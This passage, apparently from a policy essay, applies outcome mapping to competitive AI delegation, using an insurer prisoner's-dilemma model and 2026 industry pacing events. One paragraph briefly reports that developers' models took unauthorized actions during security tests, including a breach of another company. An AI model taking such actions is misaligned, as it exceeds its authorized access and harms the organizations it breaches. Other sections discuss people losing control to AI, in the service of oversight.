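| 3 | −11 | −7 | −82 |
| 5 | −9 | −5 | −70 |
| 9 | −5 | −1 | −46 |
| 10 | −4 | – | −40 |

If a program persuades three of the ten firms to keep review, its progress markers will show 30% success. This does some good, since the firms' combined loss falls from 100 to 82. But the seven firms that ignored the program are each 3 better off than before, and the three that listened are each 1 worse off. Managers at those three can see that their competitors each lose 4 less than they do, and will probably drop review again once the program's staff stop visiting.

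Persuading more firms doesn't remove the problem. Once five firms keep review, each of them is better off than when no firm kept it, but each could still gain 3 by dropping it.

A penalty above 3 for unreviewed work would change every firm's choice. Firms respond to the penalty they expect, so if inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 30. If the penalty works, no firm pays it, and each ends up 6 better off than when they had all dropped review. A manager could therefore sensibly lobby for a penalty on her own firm, as long as it also applied to the other nine.

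The model is too pessimistic in some ways. Real firms make this choice year after year, so they could agree that if any firm drops review, the rest will too. Compared with keeping its word, a firm that cheated would gain 3 in the first year and lose 6 in every later year. Such an agreement could last without a fine, but only if the other firms could detect cheating, which is why outside checks matter.

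Firms that keep review might also lower its cost for others, for instance by training reviewers who later change jobs. Suppose each firm that keeps review lowers the cost for every other firm by 0.5. If three firms kept it, each would pay 3 and could still gain 2 by dropping it. If eight kept it, each would pay only 0.5 and would be worse off dropping it, and the last two firms would have good reason to join. A program that persuaded only three firms would therefore probably fail to keep them, while persuading eight might soon bring in all ten. The invented institute should therefore concentrate its 12 deployers in one industry instead of spreading them over four.

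### What to change in the outcome map

Judging by the model, most strategies should target the firms' surroundings, the bottom row of the strategy map. If a public buyer hires only insurers whose reviewers pass a test with planted errors, an insurer whose reviewers fail loses the contract, which works like a fine. A professional body's rule on signatures can have a similar effect.

The institute could also treat the rivals as one boundary partner. Earl and colleagues group organizations when a program wants the same change from each, and then count how many have changed. For firms in a prisoner's dilemma, that count can rise while the firms that changed get worse off. The outcome should instead be an agreement among them:

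> The institute intends to see ten insurers that agree on a minimum standard of review, let an outside inspector check that they all meet it, and accept a penalty large enough to remove the gain from breaking the standard.

Finally, the institute could choose a boundary partner that can impose the penalty. It set legislators and regulators aside earlier because it had little access to them. That was reasonable for work with public buyers but probably a mistake for insurers, because one regulator that fines firms for unreviewed refusals could achieve more than three persuaded insurers. The institute might reach the regulator through its professional bodies, and the first marker could be that the regulator asks every insurer how many cases each reviewer handles.

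### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short letter that describes a similar trap. The signers write that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Automating it would be competitive delegation within the developers themselves. The signers warn that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, but they say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

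The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that they hadn't yet asked any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, rather than a pause itself.

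The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 1,134 people had signed by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymously. The total passed 1,200 the next day. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In the model, too, the head of a firm might want an outside constraint, because she can't control the other nine firms.

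OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter. A strong rival explanation is that both companies' models had recently taken unauthorized actions during security tests. Altman said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, another AI company, had forced OpenAI to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Each company had decided on its own to pause and could resume in the same way.

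### From a letter to a lawsuit and an accord

In mid-September, Amodei published an essay calling for governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together. He thought rivals would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, before they could discuss some safety matters. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

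On September 18, four consumers sued those three developers and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

Whatever the court decides, the case shows that adopting an agreement among rivals as an outcome can create legal risk. Meetings and joint statements are good progress markers for such an agreement, but they could also be evidence of a cartel. A court might order the institute to hand over its outcome journal. The institute should consult a competition lawyer before it brings insurers together and, if possible, ask a regulator to lead the talks.

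The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggested giving an industry group narrow antitrust exemptions under an arrangement like section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The group would share safety practices, pay for an independent body to check its members, and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on a slowdown could also use the talks to protect their lead over smaller competitors. But without some protection, the companies most willing to coordinate take the greatest legal risk.

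The White House chose something weaker, a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". The lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws also urged developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, although legislators are among the few people who could impose a penalty.

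At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside each company. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally.

The six markers below are invented. They compare what the developers, taken as one partner, had done by early December 2026 with what a joint outcome would require.

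| Grade | Marker for the developers as a group | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | 1. Senior staff at competing developers say publicly that none of them can slow down alone. | They did so in the July letter. |
| Expect to see | 2. Developers meet to discuss coordination. | OpenAI said in September that it had been working with two rivals. |
| Like to see | 3. Every developer gives outside evaluators the same access. | The accord calls for outside evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some inside the company. |
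| Like to see | 4. Developers publish one limit on automated research, and say what triggers it and what ends it. | Amodei has proposed a speed limit in law. The developers have not published a joint one. |
| Love to see | 5. Developers accept a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the limit. | The accord is voluntary. |
| Love to see | 6. Every developer keeps the limit when one of them could take the lead by breaking it. | They have no joint limit to keep. |

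A program that counted the employees it persuaded would have recorded more than 1,200 successes in two days. The developers have met the two easiest of the group's markers and part of the third. The signers chose the right actor, since the US government could penalize developers in the United States, but a government with that power may not want to use it. The closest the US government came to the international effort the signers had asked for was probably an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in November.

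### Whether one developer could go first

Not everyone accepts that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argued in August that nobody at a leading developer should be working on more capable models. He thought the danger was great enough that it made sense for even one company to stop alone, and that each company that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. In the ten-firm model, a firm that lost more than 4 from its own decision to drop review would keep review whatever its rivals did. Irving's second point resembles the version in which each firm that keeps review reduces what the others lose by keeping it. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree with Irving but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

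Amodei gives a more commercial reason for going first, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. If keeping review brought an insurer recruits or customers worth more than 3, the insurer would keep it even if dropping it carried no penalty.

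Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, which it uses to justify building the technology it warns about. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the recruiting effect is real but objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence. Amodei himself doesn't rely on example alone, since he also asks for legislation. An institute could still use the effect for cheap practices, such as a better review screen, but the effect is much less likely to lead a competitor to quadruple its number of reviewers.

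### Partners who prefer things as they are

In the model, the insurers lost so much when they all dropped review that they wished they had all kept it. Suppose instead that each firm that drops review costs every insurer only 0.3, because the people whose claims it wrongly refuses bear the rest. If all ten drop review, each loses 3, which is less than the 4 it would pay to keep it. The insurers are then better off without review and have no reason to sign an agreement or ask for a penalty, although a penalty above 3.7 would still change their behavior.

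Earl and colleagues say that successful programs don't try to change partners "in ways they do not want". This is a good principle for a foreign donor working with a poor village, and the manual warns donors about their power over the people they fund. But a large insurer has far more power than an institute with five staff. If the institute pursued only changes the insurer wanted, the insurer could veto any measure that would protect its claimants.

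The Outcome Mapping Practitioner Guide calls hostile or ignorant actors "future boundary partners who don't know it yet", whom the program will recruit once it has worked out how and done the preparatory work. This is sound advice for dealing with managers who have never heard of override rights, but it is much less helpful with those who understand these rights and know what they would have to give up by granting them.

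In a 2006 online discussion among practitioners, one asked how to get political leaders to accept that their own behavior needed to change. Another participant recommended asking leaders how their system should change, to make the question less personal. A practitioner in Zimbabwe had held a workshop to clarify the roles of donors and ministry officials, and found that it gave the program more chances to influence them. A program in Indonesia had recruited a few respected senior figures whom its other partners would listen to. A dairy project in Kenya had reached policymakers through local government departments and civil society groups.

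The most detailed reply suggested keeping the method's vocabulary out of the conversation, running pilot projects, and getting to know people who might be powerful in a few years. It also suggested using peer pressure, on the grounds that Peru's economic policy tends to follow Chile's.

These are good ways to reach someone who is busy, proud or badly informed, but they don't resolve a conflict of interest. Suppose the institute runs a pilot at an insurer and finds that careful review would overturn 500 wrongful refusals a year. The insurer may decide to hire reviewers if most of those customers would otherwise have sued. But if hardly any would have appealed, the insurer learns from the pilot how much money it saves by not reviewing refusals carefully.

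The institute needs to know which kind of firm it is dealing with. When a regulator publishes a draft rule, the institute should read the firm's response to the consultation and find out what the firm's trade association is lobbying for. These are better evidence than managers' answers when asked whether they would support a rule that also bound their competitors. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to say yes, but so does a firm that expects no such rule to pass.

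Observers already disagree about how to read Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei said so. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank supervisors, because supervisors are effective only when serious government penalties back them.

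Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he asks for binding rules. He also says states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for that. Anthropic's support for a specific bill with penalties that would cost it money would be stronger evidence.

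### A separate plan for pressure

If a firm benefits from the harm and opposes any rule against it, the institute should stop listing it as a boundary partner. The institute can still use outcome mapping with people who can put pressure on the firm, such as regulators, journalists and lawyers for refused claimants, and who can agree to their own progress markers. The institute would keep a private list of what it hopes to see from the firm, along with signs of resistance, such as moving claims work to another country.

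This kind of pressure has a precedent in outcome mapping. The Tanzanian forest groups found that media campaigns influenced the forestry division more than villagers' reports did. In August 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders applied similar pressure when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their past pledges to stop if they couldn't control their systems, and said that the Senate would act if they didn't. A dated copy of a company's promise can therefore be useful even after the company has weakened that promise.

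A small institute will find it difficult to put pressure on a deployer itself, because its deployers tell it things in confidence. If an insurer's caseload figures appeared in a complaint to the regulator, the other 11 deployers would probably stop talking to the institute. The institute should tell every deployer at the first meeting what it may publish, and leave most of the pressure to a strategic partner, such as the caseworkers' union or a claimants' group. If a deployer turned hostile in month 18, the institute could give that partner its published research and any public records it had collected, but not its journal.

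## When behavior changes but the risk does not

A partner can change its behavior as a program hoped and leave the risk almost unchanged. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its models' alignment and the security around their weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

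Most people writing progress markers for a developer would have graded such a step "love to see", because the company had accepted a delay while competing with other developers, and no accident had forced it to.

A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

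### How six weeks became two or three days

The Project uses a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland's estimate assumes that Anthropic stopped pretraining but carried on with research. Its researchers could presumably keep improving their methods, so the training run that starts in January would be better than the one planned for November. On that assumption, each week of delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of half a day at most. The model gives a longer postponement about half the time, and Lifland thinks the median is slightly too low.

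In the same essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants a law that would require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of both waiting periods, assuming that developers kept to them throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

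| Step | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

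Someone grading behavior would probably give Anthropic more credit for six weeks than for 14 days. Lifland's figures reverse that order, because the wait applies again to each new model and its effects add up.

Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*) ran the waiting periods through the Project's model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their results fit Lifland's but don't independently confirm his, since both come from the same model. Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) compares the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Either wait would fall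 well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

These critics want much more than Amodei proposes. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, so he has reason to find small steps disappointing. But he also supports several of Amodei's proposals, including the waiting period. A more serious limitation is that his estimate covers only timing. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the risk could fall even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

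Amodei's defenders can also reply that one company's step matters mainly because it moves others. Amodei argues that the leading company does the most to pull its rivals upward, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. There is some evidence that rivals respond to him. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the day it appeared, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

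Agreeing in public is easy, however. If every rival copied the six-week delay but carried on with its research, dangerous capabilities would probably arrive only days later. The reply therefore works only if the delay leads to something bigger, such as a waiting period that binds every developer. An institute that relied on this argument should write down what it expects rivals to do next, and by when. Otherwise it could keep claiming that the delay had influenced rivals, whatever they did.

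Staff who followed the outcome mapping manual wouldn't learn any of this from their journals. Earl and colleagues argue that "for each change in state there are correlating changes in behaviour". Even if this is true, some changes in behavior may not improve the state of the world. The manual includes a worksheet for reviewing a program's logic, but staff can review that logic without finding out whether it is correct. Earl and colleagues had good reasons not to hold programs responsible for impact, but a program on structural AI risk still needs to know when its partners' progress has stopped reducing the risk.

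### Markers that partners meet on paper

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the pause on later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so egregious that someone would probably expose it. From outside the company, a real delay looks the same as an ordinary gap between training runs. To tell them apart, the institute would have needed a dated copy of the original schedule before the announcement.

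People are more likely to meet a marker only on paper once they know others judge them by it. Mowshowitz worries that some of Anthropic's recruits may praise a practice to rival companies only to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would give those rivals a false idea of how much recruits care about it. Disclosure has a similar weakness. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) cites Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

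Better wording can remove some of the temptation to get around a rule. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) considers a rule that makes developers test each new version of a model for a fixed period before using it internally. If the rule also stopped them from training the next version, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, so annawang would let training continue. The testing period would start when the developer gave an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so the developer couldn't later change the date or swap the model.

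Even a well-written marker can fail. Suppose an insurer tests its reviewers with planted errors, and the reviewers notice that planted claims never have handwritten notes attached. Without anyone at the insurer cheating, their detection rate for planted errors could rise from 30% to 80% while they miss as many real errors as before.

The best repair is to track one or two measures of the end state alongside the map. The institute could draw 300 refused claims at random, 25 from each of its 12 deployers, and pay independent assessors to decide them again. It would count the wrong refusals that nobody had corrected, and it could also record how long those claimants had waited for a review by someone with the power to reverse the decision. If detection rates rose while wrong refusals stayed the same, the institute would know that either the tests or its reasoning was flawed.

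A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate. If 10% of the refusals were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. A later fall to 8% could be chance, but a fall to 3% almost certainly wouldn't be. At an hour and a half per case, each round would take 60 working days. Two rounds, one at the start and one near the end, would use about 3% of the institute's staff time. Strain on the institute's relationships with deployers may be a bigger problem, because they would have to open files that might embarrass them or help a claimant sue.

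The result is still outcome mapping, which Earl and colleagues offered as a supplement to other kinds of evaluation. But the institute shouldn't claim credit when the number of wrong refusals falls, and its funder shouldn't tie payment to that number, because that would give the institute a reason to choose deployers with easy claims.

### Gains that other actors cancel

The 300 files come from the institute's own partners, so they can't show what is happening elsewhere. As in the ten-firm model, a firm that drops review gains on those that keep it, and it can use that gain to take their customers. Suppose the market for AI-assisted claims changes like this over three years:

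| | Share of all claims at the start | Claims with effective review at the start | Share of all claims at the end | Claims with effective review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's 12 deployers | 40% | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| All other firms | 60% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| Whole market | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |

The institute's partners have more than doubled their rate of effective review, which an outcome journal would record as three years of success. But they now handle fewer of the claims, and the other firms have cut back on review, so a claimant chosen at random is no better protected than before.

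*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes the same pattern in AI regulation. When a rule restricts one set of actors, risk can move to places without rules, or from visible firms to ones that outsiders can't easily inspect. Compliance can then rise without reducing harm. Paz argues from the general behavior of complex systems, so the institute would have to find out how much risk moves this way in its own market.

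To do so, it could keep a watch list of perhaps five insurers it doesn't work with. Each year it would record a few facts about each insurer, such as its market share, the number of claims staff and how many refusals claimants overturn on appeal. At five days per insurer per year, this would take 75 working days over the program. The information would be worse than what partners provide, because nobody at these firms has agreed to answer questions. The institute would depend on regulators' statistics, claimants' lawyers and the caseworkers' union.

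If the watch list shows that the five insurers have cut review, the program didn't necessarily push the risk toward them, since they might have done the same without it. But a market where three-quarters of claims lack effective review is equally dangerous whatever the cause.

The watch list goes beyond outcome mapping because it covers firms that the program doesn't work with. The institute should keep it anyway and use it to decide which actors to include in the map. If the list suggests that outside firms are canceling its partners' gains, the institute should spend less time on individual insurers and more on the regulator.

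### Progress that comes too late

Progress markers have an order but no deadline. That works for a village that can learn to maintain its water filters next year if it fails to this year. It works less well for competitive delegation, because an organization that hands over a decision may lose the people who could take it back.

Suppose an insurer has 40 assessors who can decide a claim without the AI system. It stops hiring, and each year 30% of the remaining assessors leave. If it switched the system off, it would need at least 24 such assessors to handle its disputed claims.

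| Month | Assessors left | Could the insurer take the decisions back? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Yes |
| 12 | 28 | Yes |
| 24 | 20 | No |
| 30 | 16 | No |

The insurer falls below 24 in about month 17. If the institute works through its markers and persuades the executives in month 30 to have people handle disputed claims again, it will formally meet its "love to see" marker, but the insurer will no longer be able to do so.

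Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation doesn't have to be permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost influence over civilization's long-term course and have no realistic way to get it back. They also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. If the systems improve faster than that capacity, the gap widens even as control improves. They acknowledge that there is no agreed scale for either quantity and that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate. Still, the idea explains how every marker could improve while the overall situation got worse.

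The time available may be short. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If the institute's 36 months began in January 2027, such a system could arrive before the institute's second year. In the invented scores for buying agencies, no agency had met a "love to see" marker even after two years.

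One forecast is a poor basis for a whole program. Lifland and colleagues had just moved their dates forward in response to an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and the group that produced the estimate wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Automating AI research is also different from replacing claims assessors. But the institute doesn't need to know the date to see that it should first protect what its partners couldn't easily rebuild. It could add these markers for deployers:

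| Grade | Marker |
|---|---|
| Expect to see | The deployer records how many of its staff could decide cases without the AI system. |
| Like to see | Contracts let the deployer keep its case data and return to its earlier procedures. |
| Like to see | Once a year, staff decide a week's cases without the AI system, and managers report the backlog. |
| Love to see | Executives keep enough qualified staff to take back disputed cases after a competitor dismisses its own. |

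These are ordinary progress markers, so the method needs no adaptation. The deployer bears most of the burden. A week's exercise for 40 assessors takes 200 working days, and customers may wait longer for their money. Executives may reasonably ask why they should pay people to practice a task that the system does well. The best answer is that the insurer would need those people if the system failed or the vendor withdrew it, whether or not the insurer cares about human influence.

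Before the program starts, the institute also needs to write stop conditions that specify when it must redesign its work. For this insurer, the condition could be that the number of qualified assessors falls below 30, which would happen in about month 10. Staff would then drop their other work with the insurer and concentrate on keeping the remaining assessors. For the whole program, the condition could be that end-state measures show no improvement for two rounds while most markers rise.

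Staff will find reasons to ignore a condition that threatens their own plans, so someone outside the team should decide whether the program has met it. The institute must also accept some false alarms. An insurer might fall to 29 assessors only because three retired in the same month. Redesigning the program in response would waste months of work and puzzle the partners, and a nervous funder might treat the redesign as failure and withdraw its money.

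Earl and colleagues want programs to reconsider their goals, methods and relationships regularly, and they call the intended impact a test of a program's relevance. A stop condition is consistent with outcome mapping if the institute uses it to test whether the program is still relevant. If the funder used it to grade the staff, the program would again be accountable for impact.

### Partners who no longer decide

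Outcome mapping assumes that the partners whose behavior a program tracks will keep making the decisions. AI can make that assumption false without changing anyone's job title. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's internal repositories, according to Fudan University. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code each quarter as in the same period of 2024. If the institute had agreed on markers with one of those engineers in 2024, she might still be reviewing code in 2026, but she would be giving each change much less attention unless reviewing had become much faster.

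The same thing could happen at a public buyer. Suppose that in month 20 an agency has an AI agent start preparing its tenders. The agent asks every bidder how a reviewer would reverse a proposal, because that question was in the old tenders. At its next review, the institute finds the questions on file and rates the marker high. In month 26, the vendor updates the agent, which now writes shorter letters and leaves the question out. The procurement officer who had learned to ask it has moved to another department, and nobody notices the omission.

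The institute could catch this by checking once a year who or what makes the decisions it tracks. Staff would pick ten recent decisions at each organization and ask who proposed each one, who could have refused, and how much time that person had. They should also ask what would have happened if everyone had been away. If a tender would still have gone out, for example, the AI system made that decision, even if a person signed it.

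At an hour per decision, checking all 42 organizations would take about 56 working days a year, or nearly 5% of the institute's time. The institute could check a third of them each year in a third of the time, but it might then learn of a change two years late. Some partners will also dislike the questions, since an officer may not want to explain that she signs whatever the agent drafts.

If a check finds that an AI system now decides, the program can still use outcome mapping, but the boundary partner should become whoever sets the system's instructions, perhaps a manager in the agency's IT department or a team at the vendor. An outcome needs a person or an organization that can choose to keep a behavior. The progress markers would then cover whether those people keep the question for bidders in the instructions and test it after each update. Staff can also test whether the system asks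 bidders the right questions, but that is product testing. If nobody at the agency or the vendor can change what the system does, the institute has no boundary partner for that decision and should treat this as a stop condition.

The institute also has to watch its own scoring, because each round requires 437 judgments and an AI system could produce them in minutes. If an agency's AI wrote a tender and the institute's AI rated it high, the journal would record a change in behavior that no person had made or seen. Before rating a marker high, someone from the institute should talk to the person who is supposed to have changed.
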